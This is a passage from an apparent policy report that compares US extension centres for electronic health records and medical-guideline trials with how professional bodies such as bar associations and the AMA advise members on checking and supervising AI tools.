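Enrolment among rural doctors suggests that the centres did not simply sign up the easiest clients. Samuel and colleagues found that by February 2012 the centres had enrolled 56% of primary care clinicians in the most rural counties, compared with 38% in cities. *Rural primary care practices and meaningful use of electronic health records* (2013) reports that participants were also more likely to come from places with high poverty and low employment. One would expect slower adoption in such areas.

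Samuel and colleagues found that 55% of enrolled clinicians had a working system at the time of their study, and only 7% were ready to claim meaningful use. But Lynch and colleagues found that by June 2013, 87% of rural participants were using electronic records and 47% had shown meaningful use, almost the same as urban participants. Progress was slower in places with a shortage of primary care doctors, where 39% had shown meaningful use. These figures leave out about 23,000 clinicians who had left the programme, for example because they retired or moved to a practice that was not enrolled. Assuming that none of them had shown meaningful use would lower the overall meaningful use rate from 48% to about 41%.

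*The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with higher rates of meaningful use in rural counties than in urban ones. Its authors had not expected this and suggest the extension centres as a plausible explanation. That would fit the enrolment figures, but they did not set out to test it. Even so, people interviewed for *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records* felt that rural areas still had too few trained health IT staff, despite the federal money for training.

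In Georgia, the extension centre at Morehouse School of Medicine announced in February 2016 that all of the more than 4,000 primary care clinicians it had targeted had reached Stage 1. That figure doesn't show how many of them would have done so without help, or how doctors outside the programme were doing. A centre paid for each client who reaches a milestone also has good reason to choose targets it can meet. Pennsylvania's extension centre, for example, cut its statewide goal from 8,700 clinicians to 5,000 after finding that more than half of the clinicians it might have helped belonged to three large health systems. The evaluators treated that change as realistic, and it probably was.

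### The price of an extra adopter

Dividing $700 million by 130,000 adopters gives about $5,400 each. Published totals for the programme range from $677 million to $720 million, which changes this figure by less than $200 either way. The figure depends far more on how many adopters would have bought a system without the centres. If half would have, the programme added only 65,000 adopters, at about $10,800 each.

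The matched comparison allows a less arbitrary guess. If participants had adopted at the same rate as nonparticipants, 58 of every 89 who adopted would have done so anyway. The other 31, or 35%, are extra adopters, and the cost per extra adopter rises to about $15,500. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 130,000 already had a system when they enrolled and needed an upgrade or help with the rules.

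The centres look like better value when judged by meaningful use. The cost was $7,000 for each of the 100,000 participants who reached it. If the centres caused the whole gap between 68% and 12%, then 82% of these participants would not have reached it without them, at a cost of about $8,500 each. The selection problem matters most here, because doctors who had signed up to seek the payment were always more likely to get it.

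These sums exclude the incentive payments. An extra adopter who collected the full Medicare payment cost the government another $44,000, far more than the help did.

The evaluation did not study patients' health, so it cannot show what they gained from the spending. Fierce Healthcare, summarizing a *Milbank Quarterly* study by the research firm Mathematica, reported that HITECH's effect on outcomes was "still unknown". The closest evidence comes from *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* (Wang, Sebek and colleagues, 2013), which followed New York City practices that had electronic records and technical support from the city's health department. It found continued improvement on measures such as blood pressure control and help to stop smoking. But all the practices had both the records and the support, so the study cannot show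 how much either contributed.

### Vendors that did not answer

Much of the doctors' trouble came from the software. Staff at the centres said that some certified systems could not produce the reports needed for meaningful use, that vendors charged extra for essential features, and that customers waited a long time for support. Some practices had to replace their system and start again. New vendors had rushed into the market while the incentives lasted, which the staff thought left too little time to fix problems.

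Many centres tried to take such complaints to vendors, which they seemed well placed to do with thousands of clients. They asked vendors for formal relationships, offered to act for their clients in disputes and proposed group purchasing deals. Many vendors did not respond, and large ones were reluctant to apply for the group deals. One centre chose its preferred vendors but could not agree contracts with them. Vendors told the evaluators that some centres asked for too many concessions in return for too little business. Doctors were not very interested either, because they tended to choose systems on a colleague's recommendation and could sometimes get a better price themselves.

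The evaluators found no reliable way round this. Many centres felt they had too little market power to deserve special treatment, and that the time spent on vendors had not helped them meet their goals. Vendors reported the best relationships with centres that picked a few locally popular products and trained their own staff to use them. One vendor's employee counted 700 vendors and 1,300 certified products, too many for any centre to know.

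Yet the same vendors did help their customers. In the telephone survey, 85% of participants and 89% of nonparticipants had received help from their vendor, and most of them said it met their needs. A vendor had a contract with the practice, and often an interest in keeping it as a customer, but usually had no such ties to the centre.

The centres did better when they reported problems to the federal office that funded them than when they dealt with vendors. They already had to enter clients' progress in a shared database to get paid. According to Lynch and colleagues, the office added a way to record the obstacles that practices met, at the centres' request. The records showed that every kind of practice had difficulty with one requirement, a written summary for patients after each visit, and the centres then tested and shared tools to deal with it. With vendors, the centres had complaints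 from scattered clients and little to offer in exchange, but the office received reports in a common format and wanted the programme to succeed.

### After the grants

The last grants were due to end by January 2016. Only 22 centres, just over a third, told the evaluators that they had secured money to continue. Most of the others hoped to charge fees, but interviewees agreed that most practices could not or would not pay. Two-thirds of the centres had never charged clients, and four of the 17 in the case studies had dropped their fees because the fees put doctors off. Experienced advisers were already leaving for hospitals and vendors. Centres that had relied on subcontractors also had the problem that doctors knew the subcontractor but had barely heard of the centre.

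The centres that survived seem to have done so largely by finding other public money. The Georgia centre was still helping doctors in April 2017, by then with new federal payment rules, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Georgia, Helping Physicians Move Forward on MACRA/MIPS, EHRs, and APMs* (2017). Health Data Management's *Regional extension centers help providers prep for MACRA* reports that the centres in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Florida became subcontractors on a federal programme for small practices. *Disseminating, implementing, and evaluating patient-centered outcomes to improve cardiovascular care* describes a project to improve heart care in Oklahoma, in which advisers from the extension centre visited practices.

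Farm extension has lasted since 1914 because the law gives it continuing funds and ties it to universities. New Mexico has copied this arrangement for health, with regional offices that link rural communities to its university medical centre, according to *Promoting community health collaboration between CTSA programs and Cooperative Extension*. Short federal programmes are still common, though. *Transforming Rural Health* (2026) notes that the current federal fund for rural health will end after five years and recommends planning its evaluation now. If the federal office had planned its evaluation of the centres this early and introduced them area by area in random order, it would have learned much more about their effect.

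### What carries over to AI

In *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*, a review of 27 articles, initial cost was the barrier that came up most often, followed by technical support. A practice buying electronic records had to choose a product, find the money and set a date for the change, and a centre could offer help at each of those points. But a chatbot may cost nothing, and a trainee solicitor or a food-bank volunteer can start using one without telling anybody, so the organisation may never realise that it needs advice.

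An AI programme would also have a different goal. The centres existed to speed up adoption, but AI tools are spreading without public help, and the habit of checking them is spreading more slowly. That makes payment by results harder to arrange. The government could verify that a doctor had a certified system and had submitted the right reports, but a checked citation looks much the same as an unchecked one. A funder might be tempted to pay for things that are easy to count, such as written AI policies or completed courses. The centres' clients improved mainly on what the programme measured, so an AI programme that paid for these things would probably get policies and certificates rather than better checking. Paying someone to compare a sample of court filings or consultation notes with their sources would be a more direct test of checking, though it would cost more.

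Another difficulty is that AI products change monthly. Centre staff could learn a handful of record systems and use that knowledge for years. Even so, the federal library of training materials was not ready when the programme began, so many centres wrote their own. A toolkit for a particular AI model could be out of date before it reached a practice, but general routines, such as opening the source of every citation, would last longer. The user groups could also adapt well, because people who use the same product every day are likely to notice when its behaviour changes and can warn each other without waiting for new guidance.

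The centres' use of trusted people and repeated visits probably transfers best to AI. About half the doctors in the survey had trouble fitting electronic records into their work, a problem that doesn't depend on the software's price. A GP who uses an ambient scribe has to find time to check the notes before the next patient, and a colleague who has solved this in a similar practice can show how. A local adviser can do nothing about risks in the AI model itself except pass on what users see.

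Doctors put up with the disruption of electronic records partly because HITECH offered them payments through Medicare (up to $44,000 each) or Medicaid. Safe AI practice has no obvious counterpart, since nobody is offering to pay solicitors to check their citations. In a licensed profession, fear of discipline might take the place of payment, so a law society that combined local advisers with its regulator's warnings would partly reproduce HITECH's mix of help and incentive. A food bank would have neither payment nor fear of discipline to motivate it, and the experience of the extension centres suggests that it couldn't pay for the help itself.

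## Does written guidance change practice on its own?

The extension centres sent people to visit each medical practice, which is expensive. Professional associations usually respond to a new risk by writing advice and sending it to every member, which is much cheaper. Medicine has tested this approach more than any other field. For decades, doctors have published clinical guidelines that recommend how to treat particular conditions, and hospital records show what other doctors did after reading them. By the early 1990s the American Medical Association had listed more than 1,200 guidelines, and Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, noted that the list was growing by over 300 a year.

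### A guideline that doctors agreed with

In June 1986 a Canadian consensus conference issued a statement recommending fewer caesarean births. Jonathan Lomas, a health policy researcher, and his colleagues surveyed Ontario hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement and compared the answers with hospital discharge records. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement*, by Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, describes the same research programme, which focused on women who had already had a caesarean and on breech births.

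The statement was a success by the usual measures. Between 87% and 94% of obstetricians knew about it, and between 82.5% and 85% agreed with it. A third of hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians also reported doing caesareans on 61.1% of women who had already had one, down from 72.2%.

The discharge records did not support this. Actual caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the rates obstetricians reported, and they had departed only slightly from their earlier upward trend. The obstetricians already agreed with the recommendations before the conference published them, so the statement could change few opinions. Many also had only a vague idea of what it said, since only 67% of their answers about its content were correct.

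The study had no comparison group, so caesareans might have risen a little faster without the statement. But it shows how far a survey can mislead the body that wrote the advice. If an association asks its members whether they check what AI tells them, their answers may be too favourable, as those of Ontario's obstetricians were.

### Teaching by a respected colleague

Lomas then led a randomised trial of ways to get doctors to follow a guideline on women with a previous caesarean. The guideline encouraged a trial of labour, which is an attempt at vaginal birth instead of another planned caesarean. The researchers randomly assigned 16 Canadian counties to three groups and picked one community hospital from each county, with 76 doctors in all.

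Eight hospitals received only the guideline, by post. In four others, the doctors also received audit and feedback, meaning that someone compared their records with the guideline and told them the result. In the last four, the researchers asked doctors which colleagues they looked to for advice, and a local opinion leader chosen this way taught the others, formally and informally, for a year. *Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates*, a later review, reports the results after 24 months.

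| What doctors received | Hospitals | Women | Attempted labour | Gave birth vaginally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline by post | 8 | 1,233 | 28.3% | 14.5% |
| Guideline, audit and feedback | 4 | 524 | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| Guideline and an opinion leader | 4 | 739 | 38.2% | 25.3% |

About ten more women in every 100 attempted labour where an opinion leader taught the guideline than where it only came by post, and about eleven more gave birth vaginally. Audit and feedback did no better than sending the guideline by post. Lomas's team reported that the opinion leaders raised the two rates by 46% and 85%, but those figures fit a comparison with the other two groups combined. Compared with the mailed guideline alone, the increases were 35% and 74%.

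This is better evidence of peer influence than the Illinois tetracycline study, in which drug advertising had reached everybody at once. Here chance decided which hospitals got an opinion leader, so a national campaign could not explain the difference. But four hospitals is a small group, so one unusual hospital could change the result a good deal. In *Local opinion leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) rated the trial at moderate risk of bias. They also noted that the researchers had assigned whole hospitals but analysed the results as if they had assigned individuals, which makes a finding look more certain than it is.

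A hospital can also change its rules, as one American hospital did when it began to require a second opinion before every caesarean. The same review that tabulated Lomas's results reports that the share of women with a previous caesarean who attempted labour there rose from 45% in 1985 to 68% in 1986 and 86% in 1987. There was no comparison hospital, and the 1985 figure rests on only 122 women. Still, the hospital could stop a doctor from going ahead, and it achieved a rise several times larger than any the opinion leaders achieved.

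### What the pooled trials found

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research, has pooled the trials of each of these methods. Its reviewers rated the certainty of the main result for each of the four as moderate, which means more research could well change the estimates.

The main source on written advice is Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020), which covers 84 studies, 32 of them randomised trials. Professionals who received printed material followed its recommendations about 4 percentage points more often than those who received nothing, with the middle half of results between 1 and 9 points. Patients' health probably changed little or not at all. Putting the material on a computer instead of paper made little difference, although only two studies compared the formats.

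Other estimates for written advice range from nothing to about twice Cochrane's figure. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, includes one review that found printed materials ineffective among primary care doctors. *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* cites a review that put the gain at 8 points and an earlier Cochrane review that put it at 2. It also describes a Canadian trial in which the local medical governing body sent some family doctors a one-page summary of a guideline on angina drugs. They prescribed no differently from doctors who did not receive it. Of all these trials, this is the closest to a professional body sending its members a notice.

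Courses, seminars and workshops change practice about as much as written guidance does. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) covers 215 studies and more than 28,000 professionals, and the typical gain was again 4 points. The average was higher, at 6.8 points, because some meetings worked much better than the rest. The reviewers could not tell whether interactive sessions worked better than lectures.

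Opinion leaders had the largest typical effect, at 10.8 points, based on 18 of the 24 trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed. Most of those trials also used other measures, such as reminders or feedback, which may account for part of the gain. When both groups in a trial got the same extra measures and only one had an opinion leader, the gain was 7.1 points. Results also vary widely. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* notes that results in an earlier version of the review ranged from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise.

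Few of the trials recorded what the opinion leaders did. One exception asked nurses to encourage more support for women in labour, in the hope of reducing epidurals. At one hospital, the nurses moved the comfortable chairs from the nursing station into the labour rooms. Most of these nurses thought informal conversations in small groups had worked best, and formal presentations and printed materials worst.

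Audit and feedback has the most evidence, with 292 studies in Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), but the typical gain is only 2.7 points, although the average is higher, at 6.2. The typical gain has fallen as trials have accumulated, from 7 points in 2003 (*Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*) to 4.3 in a later version of the review with 140 trials (*No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*). Feedback seems to work better when it concerns the individual rather than the team, compares that person with the best performers, comes from a colleague they already know and includes a plan for improving. Lomas's trial found no gain from audit, but it tested audit in only four hospitals and could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

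### Out of 1,000 members

Suppose an association has 1,000 members and half of them already check every citation that an AI tool gives them. If its written advice worked as well as guidance did in the typical medical trial, this is how many more would start checking.

| Method | Typical gain, in points | Extra members who check | Middle half of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or emailed guidance | 4.0 | 40 | 10 to 90 |
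| Educational meetings | 4.0 | 40 | 3 to 130 |
| Opinion leaders | 10.8 | 108 | 35 to 146 |
| Audit and feedback | 2.7 | 27 | 0 to 86 |

After the email, 540 members check their citations and 460 do not. With opinion leaders, 392 still do not. The association could use all four methods, but it could not count on gaining the 215 extra members that their separate effects add up to, because many of the trials already combined methods.

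These are approximations, because the trials measured how often professionals did the right thing, not how many of them changed. Among 1,000 members, a gain of 4 percentage points could mean that 40 start checking every citation, or that all 1,000 check four more citations in every 100. The first change would make 40 members safe, while the second would make everyone slightly less likely to be caught out but leave nobody safe.

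Email still looks attractive on cost. If it costs £1 a member to write and send, the association pays £25 for each member who changes their practice. An opinion-leader programme would match that only if it cost £2.70 a member or less, and finding the right people and giving them time to teach would probably cost more. None of the opinion-leader trials reported costs, so how much more is unknown. An association with a small budget has good reason to send the email, as long as it does not assume that this solves the problem.

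### Why people who know the advice don't follow it

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) sorts the obstacles into three stages. A doctor has to know about a guideline, then accept it and then be able to act on it, and can fall short at any stage. The paper drew on 76 studies containing 120 surveys, and 70 of those surveys asked about only one kind of obstacle. A researcher who asks only whether doctors have heard of a guideline will naturally conclude that it needs more publicity.

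However, in 78% of the surveys that measured awareness, at least a tenth of doctors did not know that the guideline existed. More doctors know that a guideline exists than know what is in it, as with the Ontario obstetricians.

Doctors object to guidelines in general, as "cookbook" medicine or a threat to their autonomy, more often than they object to any particular one. Others accept the advice but doubt that they can carry it out or that it will help. In the typical survey, 13% doubted their own ability, 26% doubted the result, and 42% reported old habits as an obstacle.

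The remaining obstacles, such as too little time, reluctant patients or an employer with other rules, lie outside the doctor's control. In 2010 American health authorities and the obstetricians' college issued guidelines in favour of a trial of labour after a caesarean. Two years later, 44% of hospitals in California still did not permit it. An obstetrician at one of those hospitals could have known and agreed with the guidelines but been unable to follow them.

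The obstacles vary even within a single guideline. *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* (Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 703 Dutch GPs about 16 recommendations from four national guidelines, and 264 replied. Of these, 94% thought the guidelines rested on sound evidence, and on average 77% said they followed a given recommendation. 76% said patients' wishes got in the way of following the advice not to prescribe antibiotics for most cases of conjunctivitis. Lack of time was the obstacle 53% cited to informing stroke patients about daily life and support groups, and 50% doubted their own ability to provide a specialised thyroid treatment. These are the GPs' own accounts, and those who replied may be keener on guidelines than the rest.

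Written guidance can inform people who don't know what to do and, if its reasons are good, persuade those who disagree. It does little about habit, and nothing about the time pressure of a ten-minute appointment. A colleague can help with habit and self-doubt by showing how the work is done, which may be why opinion leaders change practice more than written guidance does. Only an employer or a regulator can change the rules or the working hours. Lomas argued that bodies promoting research should use several routes at once, including colleagues, administrators, payment and public pressure. He also noted that the Canadian doctors' mutual insurer sent its members bulletins with examples of malpractice cases, which reportedly had considerable influence on what doctors did.

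### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

The medical trials suggest that a notice telling members to check AI output will lead about one in 25 of them to change what they do. AI guidance may not be similar enough to clinical guidelines for that figure to be a useful estimate.

AI guidance has weaker foundations than clinical guidelines, which usually rest on trials that a sceptical doctor can read and often stay sound for years. The angina guideline in the Canadian trial was three years old when the governing body summarised it. AI guidance of the same age would date from about the time a tax tribunal found that someone had relied on invented cases, and the tools have changed greatly since. A GP who wants to know which errors an ambient scribe is most likely to make may find no settled answer.

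Lomas assumed the advice was right and asked only how to get people to follow it. He acknowledged that practitioners sometimes ignore guidance because they think it won't help their patients. That is a bigger worry with AI, because a professional who ignores an outdated rule about a tool may be using good judgement. A body could therefore expect its advice on a particular product to persuade fewer people than a clinical guideline would, though advice on general routines should do better.

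The Cochrane review found that meetings tended to have larger effects when the behaviour was simple, the outcome was important, few people were already doing it, and the aim was to do more of something rather than less. Confirming that a cited case exists is simple, and failing to do so can have serious consequences. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument is harder. Advice to food-bank volunteers not to use chatbots for benefits questions is less promising, because it asks them to do less of something convenient. These patterns come from comparing trials that differed in many ways, so they are only a rough guide.

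AI users may also have fewer old habits to break. Someone who started using a chatbot last month has no long-established routine, so early guidance might shape the habits they form. Those habits can still lapse, though, if the tool is usually right.

Regulators can also discipline people who ignore their notices, an advantage that the trials mostly did not test. The Ontario researchers thought guidelines were unlikely to change practice quickly without incentives, and they wanted those incentives to operate locally. Discipline works best where others are likely to notice the lapse. An opponent or a judge may look up a false citation, but nobody may ever reread an error in a patient's notes. The 4-point figure is therefore probably too low for a regulator's notice about court documents. It may be too high for advice to charities, which usually comes without a penalty and often without follow-up.

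An association could find out how well its own advice works, but it would need a comparison group, because behaviour can change for other reasons after the advice is sent. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) tested opinion leaders and feedback in the treatment of heart attacks. Use of lidocaine, a drug already falling out of favour, dropped by about half in both the programme and comparison groups. Without the comparison group, the programme would have appeared to cause the drop. Similarly, better AI tools or a well-publicised court case could change practice and make a notice that nobody read appear effective.

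The association could instead send its guidance to a random half of its members first, then check a sample of documents from both groups against their sources. If 50% of documents pass without the guidance, it would need to check about 2,400 from each group, each written by a different member, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point gain. With only a few hundred documents, it would probably miss an effect of the size that evidence from medicine suggests.

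## What have professional bodies told their members about AI?

Bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, have regularly advised American lawyers about AI since 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented (*Mata v. Avianca*). Some of these associations also regulate lawyers. California's advice appeared in November 2023, Florida's in January 2024 and New York's first report in April 2024. The national reference point is the American Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), better known as Formal Opinion 512. *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* (Walter, 2026) lists later opinions from North Carolina, Oregon and Texas.

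The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026, is one of the most detailed sets of guidelines so far. The 20 guidelines take up only about 11 of its 96 pages. Most of the rest is commentary, including about 19 pages on competence, 12 on supervision and three on confidentiality. According to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026), the association hopes the guidelines will keep legal decisions in human hands, reduce bias and prevent the unauthorised practice of law.

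### How old duties became AI rules

Each US state has its own rules of professional conduct for lawyers, mostly adapted from the American Bar Association's Model Rules. In New York, the courts adopt the rules and their grievance committees investigate lawyers who may have broken them. The bar association is a voluntary body that can do neither. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, describes the guidelines as guidance, not an amendment to the rules. Ignoring a guideline is not itself an offence, but a lawyer who does so may well have broken the rule behind it.

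The guidelines follow the order of the rules.

| Existing duty | New York's AI guidelines |
|---|---|
| Competence | 1A, competent use of AI tools; 1B, bias, reliability and consequential uses |
| Diligence | 3A, verification of AI-assisted work; 3B, recording, transcribing and summarising conversations |
| Communication | 4A, disclosure and consent |
| Fees | 5A, fees and expenses |
| Confidentiality | 6A, data governance; 6B, confidentiality when using AI tools |
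| Honesty towards the court | 8A, accuracy and court submissions |
| Supervision | 9D, nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems; 9E, agentic AI and systems authorised to act |

Opinion 512 uses the same method. It explains what existing duties, which mention no particular technology, would require of a lawyer using AI. This is quick, and it needs no new law because the duties are already enforceable. However, it is easy to miss a risk that no existing duty covers.

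### Checking, confidentiality and recording

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest account of what these duties involve day to day. Unlike the New York State Bar Association, the State Bar of California licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers. Its guidance divides competence into two parts. Before using an AI system for legal work, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what it can do, where its data comes from and how it fails. Afterwards, the lawyer must review, verify and correct what it produces, which includes catching invented cases and keeping control of strategy.

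The amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Under Opinion 512, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

That is sensible, but a small test proves less than it seems to. If a lawyer checks 30 of 500 contract summaries at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9.5% (at 95% confidence), or around 45 faulty summaries among the other 470. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the lawyer would have to find no mistakes in about 300. The test also becomes out of date if the vendor changes the model, which is why California tells lawyers to reassess their tools periodically.

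Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what its users enter. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. California similarly bars lawyers from entering confidential information into a tool that poses material risks to that information unless the client has given informed consent. California lawyers must also look beyond the vendor's marketing, for example by reading its terms and privacy policy or asking an IT specialist.

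Clients can create the same problem themselves. The Florida Bar has proposed that lawyers warn clients that the clients' own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A client who asks a chatbot whether to settle may create a record that the other side could demand.

Recording software raises both issues because it sends a conversation to an outside company and then produces an account of it that may be wrong. The New York City Bar Association, which is separate from the state association, told lawyers in December 2025 to get informed consent before using AI to record or summarise conversations with clients. Its *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) covers witnesses, opposing lawyers and other outsiders. Lawyers may use AI to record these people if they have permission, but Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against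 Recording Nonclient Calls* reports the association's warning that being allowed to do so doesn't mean they should.

Bar associations are less definite about whether lawyers should tell clients that they use AI. New York's April 2024 report advised lawyers to tell them. California's current guidance says lawyers must consider telling them, taking into account the risks, the work and the client's sophistication. Under Opinion 512, lawyers must tell clients who ask, and clients whose significant decisions the AI's output will influence.

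### Who pays for the checking

The New York State Bar's advice on fees may encourage lawyers to check AI output more than a warning would. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that lawyers may not charge clients for time saved by AI or time spent learning a new tool, but according to Captain Compliance, they may charge for checking AI output. California also allows lawyers to bill for time spent writing prompts and reviewing results.

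Suppose a memo that used to take six hours now takes one hour of prompting and editing and an hour and a half of reading the cases. At $300 an hour, the lawyer may bill $750 instead of $1,800. Reading the cases accounts for $450 of that, so a lawyer who skips it earns less. Hourly billing therefore gives lawyers a modest incentive to check the work, paid for by the client, whereas a government subsidy encouraged medical practices to adopt electronic records.

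Fixed fees create the opposite incentive, because the lawyer earns nothing extra for time spent checking. California suggests them as one way to reflect the time that AI saves. They may well be fairer to clients, but a firm that adopts them needs another way to protect time for checking.

### Software as a member of staff

Guideline 9D groups automated systems with nonlawyers and vendors. The idea is that lawyers have always relied on nonlawyers, such as paralegals, translators and copying firms, and been responsible for supervising them. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed the title of its rule on supervising nonlawyers from nonlawyer "assistants" to "assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to outside services as well as employees.

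For managers, this means written policies and training. California expects firms to say clearly how staff may use AI, to train both lawyers and other employees, and to update the policies as tools change. A junior lawyer told to use a tool improperly must exercise independent judgement rather than simply comply. For outside vendors, Opinion 512 draws on earlier advice about outsourcing. Lawyers should check a tool's reliability and security, whether the vendor keeps what they submit, and how far the vendor limits its liability.

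The comparison with staff works well for a tool that only drafts, because a supervisor can closely read and correct its work as they would a new paralegal's. But a paralegal can explain a decision, remembers last week's correction and may lose their job over a serious mistake. Software can also change overnight when the vendor updates it, and thousands of firms may be using the same product. One paralegal's mistake stays local, but a fault in a shared model can reach all of those firms in the same week, while each supervising lawyer sees what looks like a single slip.

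### Agents that can act

Agentic AI can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human supervision. The Florida Bar's proposed opinion uses the example of a lawyer who gives such a system broad access to manage a calendar. The system could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, contact invitees and draft agendas. Robert quotes the warning that each task carries its own risks. Reading the email affects confidentiality, recording requires consent, and messages to invitees go out in the lawyer's name.

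A lawyer using a chatbot can check the text before anyone else sees it. But an agent preparing a court filing might email the other side to confirm a date before the lawyer has read the filing. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) therefore argues that lawyers have to control what a system is allowed to do as well as check what it writes. New York gave agents their own guideline, 9E, separate from the one on vendors and automated systems.

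Florida and California have taken different approaches to AI agents. Under Florida's proposal, agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Clients would have to know when they are communicating with an agent and when an agent is recording. California rules out a few acts completely, such as letting an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself. For most other work, the more autonomy and access a system has, the more the lawyer must supervise it. An agent may not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, and lawyers must limit which email accounts, client files and internal systems it can reach.

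A ban on certain tasks is easier to follow, and for others to check, than a sliding scale like California's. In trials of medical education, meetings tended to have larger effects when the behaviour they taught was simple, which favours Florida's approach. But Florida's ban on "anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement" is no simpler than California's scale, and arguably covers most legal work. The specific bans on depositions and negotiation will probably have most of the effect, though they are also the part most likely to look too strict in a few years.

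A committee is due to vote on Florida's proposal in December 2026. If it passes, the final vote will probably come in spring 2027, more than three years after the state's first AI opinion. California's update began in August 2025, when the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider addressing agentic AI. The State Bar has also been preparing amendments to the conduct rules, which would carry more weight than guidance.

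### Doctors ask more of developers

The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body for US doctors, released a governance framework for agentic AI in October 2026, about two weeks before New York approved its guidelines (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Much like New York's bar association, the AMA has influence but no power to punish, because state medical boards license and discipline doctors.

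Its earlier *Principles for Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use* (2023) partly resemble the lawyers' advice. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it stresses that the software assists people. The principles say that when AI directly affects a patient's care, access to care or medical record, doctors and patients should be told and the use should be documented. For those uses, the instruction to disclose is firmer than California's.

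The biggest difference is over liability. Since 2019, American Medical Association (AMA) policy has been that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients should accept liability for the system's failures and insure themselves against it. An employer or insurer that requires doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear the liability. The AMA also opposes contract terms that stop doctors from disclosing flaws or harm to patients. It has since proposed a separate framework for clinical AI liability, which calls for clear accountability.

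Bar ethics committees interpret rules that apply only to lawyers, so they rarely have reason to say what developers owe. The AMA addresses its policy to lawmakers, hospitals and companies, and can ask them for anything, though none of them has to agree. Doctors gain when developers pay for harm, which is a reason to treat the AMA's position with some caution. But holding developers responsible is reasonable whoever benefits, because the developer, not the doctor, can retrain a diagnostic system.

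### Planners, authors and social workers

The CFP Board, which controls who may use the title Certified Financial Planner in the US, set rules on technology before chatbots became popular. Its standards of conduct, adopted in 2018, require planners to take reasonable care in choosing any technology, understand its assumptions and have a reasonable basis for believing that its results are reliable. Assumptions can change a retirement plan greatly. If a plan assumes 7% annual growth, $100,000 becomes about $543,000 after 25 years, compared with about $339,000 at 5%.

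A conventional calculator displays the growth rate it assumes, so a planner can question it. A chatbot might use a rate without stating it, or use different rates on different days. Planners who took their standard literally would often have to get a chatbot to state its assumptions and then redo the calculations in software they understand.

Authors face a different risk, to their contracts and livelihoods. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, advises its members not to let AI write for them, and to tell their publisher if a manuscript contains AI-generated text. Since January 2025 it has offered a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a person wrote, relying largely on the author's word. The Guild gives this advice while suing OpenAI over the use of members' books in training.

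The *Code of Ethics* of the US National Association of Social Workers requires social workers to get informed consent before recording a client and to take reasonable steps to protect electronic records. Most of its technology provisions date from 2017. The consent rule plainly covers an AI note-taker, but a parent who fears losing custody of a child may not feel able to refuse. A volunteer doing similar work for a charity may have no such code to follow.

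| Body | Main risks | What members must or should do | Who checks | Binding? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State Bar Association | Fabrication, bias, breach of confidence, unsupervised agents | Verify AI-assisted work; supervise vendors and automated systems | The lawyer and supervisors; courts and grievance committees if a rule is broken | No, but the rules behind it are | The guidelines recommend periodic updates |
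| American Bar Association | False output, breach of confidence, unfair fees | Understand the tool; check in proportion to the task; get consent for tools that learn from users' input | The lawyer; state authorities enforce their own rules | No | New opinions |
| State Bar of California | The same, and loss of control over agents | Review all output; limit agents' access; reassess after changes | The lawyer; the State Bar can discipline | Guidance, but the duties behind it are binding | A 2026 version replaced that of 2023 |
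| American Medical Association | Harm to patients, unclear liability | Disclose and document AI use that affects care | The doctor; medical boards under their own rules | No | New policies and frameworks |
| CFP Board | Unreliable results | Understand the tool's assumptions | The planner; the Board can withdraw the title | Yes, for certified planners | Revised standards |
| Authors Guild | Lost work, breach of contract | Avoid AI-written text; tell the publisher | The author, and sometimes the publisher | Only through a contract or the mark's terms | Revised advice |
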